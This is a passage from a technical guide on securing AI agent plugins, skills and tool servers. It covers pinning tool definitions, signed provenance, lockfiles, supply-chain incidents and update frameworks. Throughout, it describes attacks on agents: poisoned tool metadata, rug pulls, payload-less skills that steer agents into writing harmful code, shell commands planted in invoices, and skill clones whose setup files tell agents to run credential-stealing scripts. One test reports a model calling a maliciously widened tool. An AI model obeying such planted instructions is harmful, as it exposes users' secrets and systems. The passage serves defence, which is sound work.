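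jkelly-dev1, in *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal project, measured what each choice would miss. The test applied eight adversarial changes and three harmless ones to tool definitions, then tried 20 ways of hashing them. A good method would detect all eight adversarial changes and raise no alarm at the harmless ones.

| What the runtime hashes | Adversarial changes caught (of 8) | False alarms (of 3) |
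|---|---|---|
| Name and description, with the text normalised | 1 | 0 |
| Name and description, with the text left alone | 2 | 1 |
| Every field in the official definition | 6 | 1 |
| Everything the server sent | 7 | 1 |
| Everything the server sent, with the text normalised | 6 | 0 |

In the project's main result, given in the first row, hashing what the approval dialog showed caught one of the eight changes. It raised no false alarms, so its operator would have had no reason to suspect a problem. The result shows which fields a pin has to cover, but one developer chose the eight changes, so it does not estimate the share of real attacks such a pin would miss.

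Normalising the text, which here means removing invisible characters and collapsing repeated spaces, eliminated a false alarm over spacing. But it also hid an attack in which invisible characters make a description appear on screen in a different order from the one the model reads. Sorting the fields and resolving internal references removed false alarms without hiding any attack, so a runtime should do both but not normalise the text.

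One change that only the wider hashes caught uses a feature from the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol. A server can mark an argument with `x-mcp-header`, which makes the runtime copy the argument's value into the header of the web request. According to the specification, network intermediaries can read that header, and developers should not mark passwords or keys this way. A malicious server could add the mark to an argument that holds an access token, and neither the name nor the description would change.

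All 20 methods missed the eighth change. The tool's input schema pointed to a document on another website, and the attacker edited that document. This is the AIR problem in a different format, so step 2 rejects outside references. The alternative is to fetch the document and hash it too.

The project also tested whether five of the changes altered a model's behaviour, using 120 calls split between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's interface accepts only a tool's name, description and input schema, so for three of the changes the project copied the altered fields into the description to make sure the model received them. Most of the five changes still had no measurable effect.

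The exception was a widened input schema, which included a new argument for an outside address. Claude refused to call the tool in all six trials. GPT called it in all six and included a ticket number that the approved schema did not have, although it left the outside address empty. Six trials per case is a small sample, but the difference between the models is a good reason not to rely on the model to notice a bad definition.

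### When to check and which server to check

A runtime can notice a changed tool definition only when it requests the tool list again, and the server suggests how long to wait. In jkelly-dev1's simulation, a server changed a definition after the runtime had approved it, and the runtime made twelve calls at 30-second intervals. When the runtime accepted the server's suggested lifetime of five minutes, nine calls went ahead before it noticed the change. Capping the lifetime at one minute reduced this to one call. Requesting the list before every call reduced it to none, but took twelve list requests instead of two.

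The figure of nine overstates the danger in that window, because the model is still reading the old definition and new text in the description cannot influence it yet. However, the runtime has no warning that the server has changed. A limit of about a minute seems a fair compromise for most tools, with a fresh check before payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

The runtime also has to record which server each digest belongs to. If it identifies servers by the names they report, an impostor can inherit a tool's approval by copying the approved server's name and the tool's definition. According to the Model Context Protocol toolkit's documentation, these names are unverified and software should not use them for security. The runtime should instead identify a remote server by the web address in the runtime's own configuration, and a local server by the command that starts it.

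### Signed definitions and ETDI

A digest recorded at first approval has the weakness of all trust on first use, because the first definition may already be an impostor's. Bhatt and colleagues propose to fix this with the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), an extension to the Model Context Protocol. A provider gives each definition a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs, then signs the whole thing. The runtime handles a signed definition in four steps:

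1. It checks the signature against the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
2. It looks up the version that the user last approved.
3. If the version is new, or if the content has changed under the same version number, it asks the user to approve the tool again.
4. It stores the approved version, permissions and digest for the next comparison.

In a second form of ETDI, an identity provider that the runtime trusts issues an OAuth token for one version of one tool and can revoke the token later.

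The signature would stop an outsider from passing off a tool as the invoice firm's, provided the runtime had obtained the firm's real key. It protects much less against the firm itself, which can also sign a harmful version. Protection then depends on step 3 and on the user reading the prompt. Bhatt and colleagues describe versions as immutable, yet if a definition changes while its version number stays the same, their sample code offers the changed definition to the user instead of rejecting it. Rejection would be safer, since an honest provider can always choose a new version number.

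They acknowledge that providers have to manage keys, that runtimes have to check signatures and ask for approval again, and that none of this helps until both sides adopt it. They have published a trial implementation, but the protocol has not adopted the idea. In the July 2026 revision, tool definitions have no field for a version, digest or signature, and change notices are only recommended. The only firm rule about trust in definitions is that runtimes must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

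A runtime can still hash definitions without any change to the protocol. Signing them needs the provider's cooperation. ETDI is one proposal for signing, and *Tool Metadata Poisoning* presents another, CTMS, which signs seven named fields of each definition. Judging by jkelly-dev1's test, a fixed list is a weak point, because a server could plant text in a field that the list leaves out. A runtime using CTMS should therefore discard the unsigned fields before passing the definition to the model.

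### Changed code behind an unchanged definition

A tool definition only describes the tool, so the server's code can change while the definition stays the same. The firm could alter its remote server so that `post_total` also sends every amount to a competitor. The tool would keep the same name, two arguments and reply, "Total posted", so the definition's digest would still match. *Tool Metadata Poisoning* acknowledges that a tool that claims to read a file but deletes it would pass CTMS.

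Bhatt and colleagues also include a digest of the server's API contract, a formal description of the requests it accepts and the replies it gives. They say this would make changes behind the definition visible, but it would do so only for changes that affect the contract. In their own example of a rug pull, a wallpaper tool still labelled version 1.0 begins to search the user's documents for financial files and upload them. It could do that while accepting the same requests and giving the same replies as before, in which case the contract's digest would not change.

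The most direct remedy is to run the server locally from pinned files, so that an ordinary digest covers its code. The user then has to install and update it, and the publisher has to release code it may prefer to keep private. Many services cannot run locally. Even when `server.py` runs on the user's laptop, the accounting service that receives the totals still runs on someone else's computer.

Remote attestation is the alternative for servers that have to stay remote. Special hardware signs a statement of which program the server is running, and the runtime compares the program's digest with a reviewed one. The publisher needs suitable machines and has to let reviewers inspect each new build, even if it updates the server every day. The statement also covers only the attested program, not other services that receive data from it. Few small publishers would accept these requirements, so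 for most remote tools the practical protection is to send less data and grant narrower credentials.

### Dependencies chosen at install time

Local code has a similar gap when it relies on other people's packages. Suppose `sum.py` needs a library, A, to read PDF invoices, and the plugin contains a file requesting "A, version 2 or later". The plugin's digest covers that request but not the package the user gets. Someone who installs the plugin in March may get version 2.1, and someone who installs it in June may get version 2.4, even though their plugin files have the same digest.

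If library A requires B and C, and C requires D, then installing the plugin brings in all four packages, although the plugin lists only A. These four are the plugin's dependency closure, which is every package it requires directly or indirectly. An attacker who controls D can change what `sum.py` does without modifying the plugin or A, so a pin has to fix the exact bytes of all four packages.

A lockfile can extend the plugin's digest to its dependencies with little extra machinery. The publisher puts the lockfile in the plugin's directory, listing the version and digest of each package the plugin depends on. Because the plugin's digest covers the lockfile, that single value fixes all the packages too. The runtime then has to use an installation mode that refuses anything not in the lockfile. If it lets the package manager look for newer versions, the plugin may run with packages that its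 digest does not cover.

A Python package distributed as source may download build tools during installation, and the project's lockfile may not cover them. Installing only prebuilt packages avoids this. Installed packages are also often stored outside the plugin's own directory. The Agent Plugins format, for example, lets a plugin keep them in its data directory, so a runtime that rechecks only the plugin's own directory at each load will miss later changes to those packages.

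A plugin's configuration may start a tool server with a command such as `npx some-server@latest`, which uses npm's launcher to run the newest published version. The digest covers the command but not the code it fetches, so the server's publisher can change what runs with every release. Naming an exact version is better, but the server's dependencies can still change unless they are locked as well.

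When a skill's SKILL.md tells the agent to install a missing library, the model chooses the command and perhaps the source, and there may be no lockfile. ClawHub's reviewer objected to the Stitch skill partly for this reason and asked for an explicit, trusted source. A runtime could go further and block installation of packages that aren't in the plugin's lockfile. The block would have to apply to the agent's network access, because a model with an open shell can download files in many ways besides a package manager.

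Publishers can also vendor their dependencies, or ship the plugin as a container image, whose digest covers the libraries and the language's interpreter too. Images can run to hundreds of megabytes, even for a small plugin. A lockfile is much smaller, but it may need a separate digest for each operating system. With all these methods, if somebody finds a security flaw in a dependency, users keep the vulnerable copy until the publisher releases an update and the runtime accepts it.

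### Harm that arises only when the model acts

A skill's behaviour can vary even if it has no links, remote tools or dependencies and its digest covers everything it contains, because a model has to interpret it. *Exploiting LLM Agent Supply Chains via Payload-less Skills* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies skills that contain only ordinary-looking prose and no harmful code. The harm arises when an agent follows the prose and writes the harmful code itself.

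In tests with three models in three agent runtimes, such skills leaked confidential data at average success rates of 36 to 62 per cent, depending on the combination, and two security scanners detected none of the original skills. The models were much weaker than the best available by late 2026, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Whatever the exact rates, the variation is a problem for pinning, because a skill that behaved safely when a reviewer tested it with one model may cause harm with another.

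*Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) points out that even a well-intentioned skill can expand what an agent does with the user's privileges. Installing a skill lets its author direct the agent from then on, without the user confirming each action. Given an instruction to "tidy up old invoices", one model might move them into a folder and another might delete them.

A pin is still useful because it stops anyone from rewriting the instructions after the review. The runtime could also record which model the reviewer used and prompt for new tests when the user switches to another. Testing every skill again for every model would be expensive, and a provider may update a hosted model without changing its name. Tests would also miss harm that appears only with particular requests or files. Limits on what the agent may read, send and delete are a more dependable safeguard because they do not depend on predicting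 how a model will interpret a sentence.

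## Provenance and what a valid signature shows

A digest pin ties a plugin to the exact bytes that somebody reviewed, but it doesn't show who made them. Provenance is verifiable information about who published a plugin, which source files it came from and which build process produced the package. Most plugins already come with unverified claims of this kind. A manifest may list an author and a repository, but whoever uploads the plugin can put anything in those fields.

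### Integrity, identity, provenance and safety

Integrity, publisher identity, provenance and safety are separate properties, but people often conflate them by treating a valid signature as a general sign that software is trustworthy. A plugin has integrity if its bytes match the digest on record. Its publisher is identified if the user knows which person or organisation controls the signing key. The plugin has provenance if the user can trace it to a particular source and build, and it is safe if its code and instructions do no harm.

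Each property can hold while the other three fail, as in these four versions of invoice-totals.

| Situation | Integrity | Identity | Provenance | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A runtime pins the first copy it sees, a malicious one from an unknown uploader | Yes | No | No | No |
| The invoice firm signs a release on a laptop where malware has altered `sum.py` since the review | No | Yes | No | No |
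| An anonymous account publishes a harmful imitation through a public build service | No | No | Yes | No |
| A stranger on a forum posts an unsigned copy that only fixes a bug | No | No | No | Yes |

The infected laptop is the case most likely to fool a careful user. The signature is valid because the malware altered the script before the firm signed the release. A record of the build would help, since anyone could compare the release with the source it was supposed to come from.

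### A signed statement about a build

Many projects now build their releases on a hosted service such as GitHub Actions instead of on a developer's laptop. The service runs the steps in a workflow file stored in the project's repository. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that links the finished package to its source.

These attestations generally use a format from in-toto, an open-source framework for recording how people make software. An in-toto statement has a subject, which lists files and their digests, and a predicate, which contains the claims about them. A build attestation for version 1.5.0 of invoice-totals might contain the following (the digests are invented and shortened).

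| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | invoice-totals-1.5.0.tgz, digest 9d04c7e1 |
| Source | Repository invoice-firm/invoice-totals, commit 7be25f0a |
| Workflow | release.yml on the branch main |
| Builder | A GitHub-hosted machine |

A user hashes the package they downloaded. If the result matches the subject's digest, the claims apply to that package, but none of them concerns what the code does.

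### Short-lived keys and a public log

Somebody has to sign the statement, and a publisher who keeps a signing key for years may lose it or have it stolen. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. Each build makes a key, uses it and throws it away:

1. The build service gives the job an identity token, a short signed message that identifies the repository and workflow. The token follows OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that many websites use for logins.
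2. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that repository and workflow. The certificate lasts about ten minutes.
4. The job signs the in-toto statement and discards the private key.
5. The job enters the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log. Like Go's checksum database, the log is append-only.

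By the time a user checks the signature, the certificate has expired, so the log entry is the evidence that the job signed during the ten minutes the certificate was valid. The firm can also watch the log for signatures in its name that it did not make.

To verify the package, the user's software checks that the digest matches, that the signature matches the certificate, that Fulcio issued the certificate, and that the log entry was made while the certificate was valid. A package from an attacker's own GitHub project would pass all of these checks, so the software also has to compare the repository and workflow in the certificate with expected values obtained from somewhere other than the package.

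### Trusted publishing

Package registries use the same identity tokens to decide who may upload. In trusted publishing, which npm made generally available in July 2025, a maintainer authorises one repository and workflow to release a package. When the workflow runs, npm exchanges the workflow's identity token for a publishing credential that expires within minutes, so the project has no permanent password that could be stolen.

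Trusted publishing controls uploads. For many releases published this way, npm also automatically generates an attestation that downloaders can check. According to npm's documentation, this works only when the repository and the package are both public and the build runs on GitHub Actions or GitLab. Releases from CircleCI, which npm also supports, get no attestation.

When GitHub (2025), which owns npm, announced the feature, it told maintainers that npm would accept releases only from the authorised workflow. According to the current documentation, however, ordinary tokens and manual publishing continue to work until the maintainer turns tokens off. A thief with an old token can therefore still release a version, although it would have no attestation.

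npm is closing part of this gap. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) gives January 2027 as the target for ending direct publishing with tokens that bypass two-factor authentication. Maintainers can already use staged publishing, in which a workflow submits a version and a person approves its release with a second factor. This seems a good arrangement for plugins too, since a thief who controls the workflow still cannot finish the release alone.

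### How SLSA grades a build

An attestation is only as reliable as the service that produces it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for grading that reliability. Its current version is 1.2, and its *Build* page defines four levels.

| Level | What it demands | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A record of who built the package, by what process and from what source | Mistakes, such as a build from the wrong commit |
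| Build L2 | A hosted service that generates and signs the record | Changes to the package after the build |
| Build L3 | A hosted service that also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

A provenance record at SLSA L1 need not be signed, so anyone can forge it. SLSA recommends L3 for most software releases, but npm's automatic attestations reach only L2.

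An attack in May 2026 exploited the difference. The attacker released 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a family of popular web-programming libraries, and all of them had valid attestations. SLSA (2026) describes how it worked:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's repository from their own copy of it. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the repository's privileges.
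2. That code planted altered files in a cache that TanStack's release workflow also used.
3. The release workflow loaded the files and ran the attacker's code, which took the identity token from the machine's memory and published the packages directly.

npm's documentation promises that such tokens "cannot be extracted or reused", but this attacker extracted one during the build. The resulting attestations listed the correct repository, workflow and branch, so even a user who compared all three with the expected values would have accepted the packages. The malware went on to infect more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

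SLSA's maintainers argue that an L3 service would have blocked this route because one build could not have poisoned another's cache. That is a fair defence of the framework, and they concede that an attacker who gets code into a trusted build by another route can still obtain a correct attestation. They also note that both workflow runs that published the packages ended in failure, so a simple alert about releases from failed runs could have shortened the exposure by hours.

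Three weeks later, an attacker used a maintainer's account to publish more than 30 malicious packages from Red Hat's cloud services. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that the attacker put a counterfeit release workflow on short-lived branches, without touching the protected main branch. The packages had valid attestations that recorded those branches, but nobody was checking that field. A rule that releases must come from `main` would have caught the Red Hat packages but not TanStack's, which did come from `main`.

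*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised npm package with valid provenance in September. Attackers evidently now target projects' release workflows themselves.

An independent rebuild is a stronger check than any comparison of names. Another party builds the package from the same commit on their own machines and compares the result with the published package. In the TanStack case, the files would have differed. The comparison works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces the same bytes, and many builds are not.

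A skill that consists of a SKILL.md and a few Python scripts has nothing to compile, so anyone can compare the downloaded directory with the commit. SLSA's build levels add little for such a plugin, and it is more useful to know how the commit got into the repository. SLSA 1.2 has a separate Source Track for this, which records whether the project required review, whether the commit met that requirement and who took part.

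### How many packages have provenance

The Python Package Index (PyPI) reported in its review of 2025 that 17 per cent of the year's uploads included an attestation. The evidence for npm is thinner. Commit's *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing* examined only 27 of the most-downloaded packages and found that about half did not use trusted publishing. Commit also sells package scores, and it dates npm's trusted publishing feature to 2023, two years too early. Adoption among npm's millions of less popular packages is probably much lower than half, since their maintainers have less time and are under less pressure to adopt it.

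An attestation also does nothing for users whose software doesn't check it. npm users can check the attestations of installed packages by running `npm audit signatures`, which is separate from the install command. In late 2025, pnpm, another package manager, added an optional setting that refuses to install a new version if its evidence of origin is weaker than that of earlier versions. This setting would block a release that a thief published with an old token if the package's earlier versions had attestations.

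### What plugin channels verify

Channels for agent plugins mostly verify who controls an account or a web domain. Few give the user a signed record of how the plugin was built.

The MCP Registry is a catalogue of tool servers that the Model Context Protocol's maintainers opened as a preview in September 2025. It holds descriptions of the servers, while their code stays in other registries such as npm and PyPI. To list a server under a name based on a GitHub account, the publisher logs in with that account. For a name based on a web domain, the publisher proves control of the domain, for example by adding a DNS record. The registry also checks that the package contains a matching server name. The invoice firm would put its server's name in the npm package's `mcpName` field, which stops a stranger from listing the firm's package as their own, but not from copying the code into a new package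 with a similar name. If the npm package has an attestation, the user's software still has to fetch and check it separately.

Commit pins in Claude Code's and Codex's marketplace catalogues let a user trace a plugin's files to a source, which is part of provenance. But a commit identifier does not establish who owns the repository, and the author's name in a catalogue entry is ordinary text. Anthropic warns users of its official directory that it does not control what the plugins contain and cannot verify that they will work as intended.

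ClawHub relies on GitHub accounts and scanning. In early 2026 it accepted skills from any GitHub account at least a week old, so an attacker could create a free account and wait a week. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 ClawHub skills and confirmed that 76 contained malicious instructions. Snyk also saw people republish the same malicious skill under new authors' names, so a ClawHub author's name alone is weak evidence of who is behind a skill.

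Marketplaces for editor extensions have gone further with signatures. Microsoft signs every extension in its Visual Studio Code marketplace, and the editor checks the signature at installation. A publisher can also earn a verified badge by proving control of a web domain and keeping a good record for six months. Because the signing key belongs to Microsoft, the signature is evidence that the package came through Microsoft's marketplace unchanged, and the user relies on Microsoft to establish who uploaded it. Many other editors use a separate registry, Open VSX, because Microsoft's terms restrict its marketplace to Microsoft products.

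### SkillJacking

AIR took over the repositories behind 925 skills and calls this SkillJacking, though AIR is the only source for that count. An attacker can sometimes take over a repository without breaking into anything. Suppose the invoice firm renames its GitHub account from invoice-firm to invoice-group. The old name becomes available, and a stranger registers it and creates a repository called invoice-totals. Any agent that still fetches the skill from the old address now gets the stranger's files.

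Most of these skills probably had no provenance. An agent that identifies a skill only by its address has no signed statement from the original publisher to compare the new files against. A commit pin would block both the replacement and legitimate updates, whereas a signature from a key that stayed with the original maintainer would distinguish the two.

An attestation tied only to the repository's name would not have solved the problem, because the hijacker's repository has the same name. npm's trusted publishing had this weakness.

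### The npm naming flaw

In October 2026 Bloom Security disclosed that strangers could have published new versions of more than 1,500 npm packages without stealing a credential. The fault lay in how npm identified the repository that a maintainer had authorised. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, explains that GitHub gives every repository and owner a permanent number, which survives renaming, and includes both numbers in its identity tokens. npm compared only the names. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) adds that this was true only until the first successful release from the repository. The attack therefore required a particular history:

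1. A maintainer authorised a repository to publish a package but never released a version from it.
2. The maintainer later renamed, transferred or deleted the repository, or gave up the account name.
3. An attacker created a repository with the old name and added a workflow file with the expected filename.
4. The attacker ran the workflow, and npm accepted its identity token and issued a publishing credential.

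Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package. The release came with a valid, accurate attestation for the attacker's repository. The provenance was still misleading because the repository had the name the real maintainer had chosen, so a user who compared names would have found the one they expected.

Sigstore's certificates for GitHub builds include the permanent numbers as well as the names. A verifier could compare the number with an earlier release's, but the vulnerable packages had no earlier release from the authorised repository. pnpm's setting wouldn't have helped either, because if the package's older versions had no attestations, the attacker's version would have looked like an improvement.

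GitHub received Bloom's report on 6 June and announced a fix on 2 October. An authorisation now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes a version, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent numeric ID. The two-day window is far better than an open-ended one, though recording the ID at the start would be cleaner if npm could do it. Plugin registries that base ownership on a GitHub account's name should store the permanent ID too.

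The vulnerable packages were mostly small, with several hundred downloads a month each on average and over a million in total. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw. GitHub prevents others from reusing the names of some popular repositories after their owners give them up, and Bloom excluded those from its count.

Bloom argues that AI agents increase the danger because they install so many packages. It estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's (reported in Adebayo, 2026, *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*). Bloom also says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the vulnerable packages. As a security vendor, it has a reason to stress the risk, but its point is sound. At such a rate nobody will read attestations by hand, so the agent's software has to check them.

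### The fake Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace for editor extensions served a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about eleven hours. Cursor's *Security notice* reports that at most 5,000 users were affected. The copy tried to install a back door that would let the attacker log in to the user's computer, but on most machines it lacked the administrator rights to complete the installation.

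Anthropic had not released the malicious version, and the attacker did not need Anthropic's account. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the breach to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for others. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to reach data in Cursor's internal systems. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that this data included another credential, which the attacker used to place the copies directly on the cache that supplied the marketplace. This bypassed any checks Cursor made when publishers uploaded extensions.

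The fake was hard to spot by inspection. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that the package differed from the genuine extension only in `extension.js`, where the attacker had inserted 66 lines before the normal code. The bundled Claude Code program was Anthropic's own, so a signature on that program alone would still have been valid.

Either provenance from Anthropic was absent or editors did not check it. The attacker could not have produced Anthropic's signature on the altered package without also stealing Anthropic's key or taking over its release workflow. Editors installed the package anyway, so they cannot have required that signature. A signature from the marketplace would have helped only if the stolen credential did not give access to the marketplace's signing key. An editor that required Anthropic's signature on the whole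 package would have rejected the altered copy from any source.

The lack of a reliable record also made the incident harder to understand. OpenSourceMalware first reported that the malicious version had come from an Anthropic employee's listing on Open VSX, and did not know whether someone had compromised that employee. Two weeks later, Cursor reported that the tampering had happened in its own cache. Cursor's account is more convincing because it rests on a longer investigation and puts much of the fault in Cursor's own systems. Investigators could have established on the first day that the malicious version was not an Anthropic release if they had had a signed record of Anthropic's releases.

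## Updates, inventories and revocation of pinned plugins

A pin blocks every change to a plugin, including security fixes. Suppose a user has pinned invoice-totals 1.4.0 and the invoice firm's account publishes 1.4.1. The new version may fix a flaw in `sum.py`, or it may come from someone who has stolen the account. Either way, the runtime keeps loading 1.4.0 until somebody approves the change.

### Strict pinning or prompt updating

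Strict pinning is useful because many supply-chain attacks reach existing users as updates. In the TanStack attack of May 2026, for example, a project whose lockfile named earlier versions would not have installed the malicious ones. Many skill loaders lack this protection. According to *skills registry threat models* (2026), they commonly update skills automatically at the next launch, without a new prompt even if the new version requests an extra secret, such as a cloud access key.

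The argument for updating promptly is that attackers can learn from a published fix where the old version is weak. A user who pins strictly and has no routine for reviewing updates stays exposed indefinitely. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of ordinary packages that count against relying on pins. One, by He, Vasilescu and Kästner, found that pinning alone does not defend against supply-chain attacks. The other, by Rahman and colleagues, found that accepting new versions automatically leaves a project with fewer outdated and vulnerable dependencies.

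Malicious releases of popular packages are often discovered within hours or days, whereas a known flaw remains exploitable for as long as the old version is in use. Waiting briefly before updating should therefore avoid much of both risks, provided that somebody then installs the update.

### Reviews, waiting periods and emergency overrides

Software projects often use a bot such as GitHub's Dependabot to detect new versions and propose changes to the lockfile, which a person then accepts or rejects. For a plugin, the proposed change would replace the old digest with the new one and show every difference in the instructions, scripts, tool definitions and locked dependencies, along with any newly requested secret. Most skills are short enough for a reviewer to read the whole change. The danger is again that reviewers will approve changes out of habit, because a single altered sentence in a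 skill can redirect the agent.

A waiting period needs less attention. The runtime ignores a new release until it has been public for a set time, which *skills registry threat models* puts at 24 to 72 hours in the package managers that use one. Waiting periods are not yet common for skills, so the first people to install a malicious version are the ones who discover it. Even if every user waits, a malicious release can still be discovered, because security companies scan new releases without depending on them and an honest publisher may notice a release it did not make.

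Waiting also delays fixes, so there has to be an emergency override. An attacker can call a malicious release an urgent fix, so the publisher's claim should not be enough to trigger one. It would be safer to limit the override to a single digest, require approval from someone who has read the change, and record who approved it. The user could also disable the plugin until the review is finished, since an agent can usually work without invoice-totals for a day, whereas a computer can't work without its operating system.

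### Package risks that carry over to skills

How much harm a delay does depends on how often old plugins have flaws that an attacker can use. Li and colleagues (a different team from the one behind *Towards Secure Agent Skills*) looked for such flaws in every skill on ClawHub in March 2026, a total of 48,682 skills from 17,130 authors. They looked for honest mistakes and excluded deliberate malware. They assumed an attacker who cannot change a skill and controls only something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

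Automated tools flagged suspicious skills first. One researcher then went through all 3,428 cases from the four main detectors, and a second independently checked samples. Finally, the team tried to exploit 40 cases in a sandbox and had a live agent use 200 flagged skills while it processed content with planted instructions. They distinguish five points at which a skill can expose its user:

| Exposure point | Carried over or new | What the study found |
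|---|---|---|
| A dependency with a known vulnerability | Carried over | 1,555 skills, but the agent's input could reach the flaw in only 47 |
| A flaw in the skill's own code | Carried over | 315 skills confirmed out of 848 flagged |
| A risky installation command in SKILL.md | New | About 910 skills, against about 40 with one in an installation script |
| A password or key in the skill's printed output, which enters the model's context | New | 22 skills confirmed, and perhaps 125 more |
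| The agent's own shell, which can run an attacker's text as a command | New | The planted command ran with 97 of the 200 skills, nearly always by this route |

The 1,555 skills in the first row are about half of those whose dependencies the tools could resolve. Of these, 78 per cent had at least one vulnerability that was already public when the skill was first published. Li and colleagues call such skills "born vulnerable" and contrast them with npm, where 93 per cent of vulnerabilities entered projects before anyone had disclosed them. The contrast is real but smaller than it looks, because a skill counts as born vulnerable even if only one of its many vulnerabilities was already public. When each pairing of a skill and a vulnerability is counted separately, the share already public falls to 58.5 per cent. The figures also depend on the versions the scanner chose where the skill's author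 had named none.

Some of these skills had pins, but the pins did not reflect any review. The study found 1,350 exact Python pins to vulnerable versions. Five authors had copied lists of everything installed on a computer into their skills, and those lists accounted for 1,158 of these pins. One list, repeated in 40 skills, accounted for 1,092.

Skill authors also publish without the lockfiles, update bots and automatic checks that help keep vulnerable versions out of mature package ecosystems. Nearly 70 per cent of the skills that use npm packages had no lockfile, whereas adoption in mainstream npm exceeds 90 per cent. At a second check six months later, 55 per cent of the skills with vulnerable dependencies had released a new version, but authors had removed or upgraded the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7 per cent of cases. This weakens the argument for prompt updating, at least on ClawHub,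 because a user who accepted every update would have taken on the risk of new code and seldom received a fix for a vulnerable dependency.

Most of the missing fixes would have made little difference to this kind of attacker. In the sandbox, Li and colleagues exploited 21 of the 22 flaws they tried in skills' own code, but none of the 14 vulnerable dependencies. Often the skill never imported the package or never called the faulty function. They conclude that registries should prioritize flaws in a skill's own code over dependency alerts. By the same reasoning, most dependency updates can wait for an ordinary review, but a fix to how `sum.py` handles its input should be reviewed quickly.

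Updating the plugin cannot fix the last exposure point. If an attacker sends an invoice with a shell command in the supplier's name, and the agent pastes that name without escaping it into the command line that starts `sum.py`, the shell runs the attacker's command before the script begins. Li and colleagues repeated the 97 successful attacks with a tool that passes arguments to the program without a shell, and the command ran in 10 cases instead of 92. They used GPT-4o mini, a weak model by late 2026, so current agents may fall for fewer such tricks. Changing the tool is still the better fix because it does not depend on how the model behaves.

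### Clones that turned malicious

A case from July 2026 shows how pins and waiting periods perform against a deliberate attacker. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces a campaign that imitated Paperclip, a popular AI tool:

1. On 2 July the attacker created a GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai and copied the source of the real project, paperclipai, into it.
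2. By 5 July the copied skills were gathering installs on skills.sh, a registry run by the company Vercel. Their files were still identical to the originals.
3. On 11 July the attacker added a file called `setup-installation.md` in seven places. It presented downloading and running a remote script as part of the supported way to install Paperclip. The script collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to the attacker.
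4. Zenity's researchers noticed the skills late on 1 August. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing about them.

The skills' main files, named SKILL.md, described legitimate tasks and referred the agent to the malicious document only when Paperclip needed installing. A reviewer who read only those files could have missed the malicious document.

By the time of the removal, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family. This total combines installs of several related skills, some from before 11 July, and Zenity Labs does not know how many people were affected. Zenity (2026) launched a service that analyses skills the same week, so it had a reason to publicise a large number. Its timeline is easier to trust because it names the commits and gives the files' digests.

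A runtime that pinned one of these skills on 5 July would have kept the harmless copy, while one with automatic updates would have fetched the malware. But someone who first installed and pinned the skill on 12 July would have pinned the malicious version. A 72-hour waiting period would not have helped, because the malware stayed up for three weeks. The same attacker also put two malicious packages on PyPI in July. Others spotted the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, so a one-day wait would have stopped both. Waiting works only if somebody finds the malware in time, and skill registries do not yet seem to have enough people looking. Zenity reports that another malicious skill went undetected for several months and passed 250,000 installs.

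### Old versions and frozen metadata

An attacker who controls an update channel can also do harm without new code. If invoice-totals 1.4.0 has a known vulnerability, the attacker can keep offering that version, with its valid signature, after the firm has released 1.4.1.

The Update Framework (TUF), begun in 2009, is a specification for update systems. Its *Security* page distinguishes rollback attacks from freeze attacks. In a rollback attack, the attacker offers files older than those the user's software has already seen. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting the same files, so the software never detects that newer ones exist.

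The defence rests on four signed files. The root file lists the keys that may sign the other three. The targets file gives the size and digest of every release, the snapshot file gives the current version number of the targets file, and the timestamp file gives the digest of the snapshot. All of them carry expiry dates, and the registry re-signs the timestamp often. To look for an update, a plugin runtime that used TUF would do the following:

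1. Fetch any newer root files in order. Enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones must have signed each.
2. Fetch the timestamp file. Reject it if its version number is lower than the last one accepted or if it has expired.
3. Fetch the snapshot and compare its digest with the timestamp's. Reject it if the version number of the targets file has gone down.
4. Fetch the targets file and check that its version number matches the snapshot's.
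5. Download the plugin and check its digest.

Suppose an attacker takes over a mirror and replays the files from the week when 1.4.0 was the newest release. A runtime that has already received the files for 1.4.1 rejects the lower version numbers. A runtime that was switched off and missed those files has no higher number to compare, but if timestamps last one day, it detects that the replayed timestamp has expired. The attacker can still prevent the update but can't hide for long that something is wrong.

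The snapshot also prevents a third attack, called mix-and-match, in which a user receives files that were never current together, such as a new tool server with an old library.

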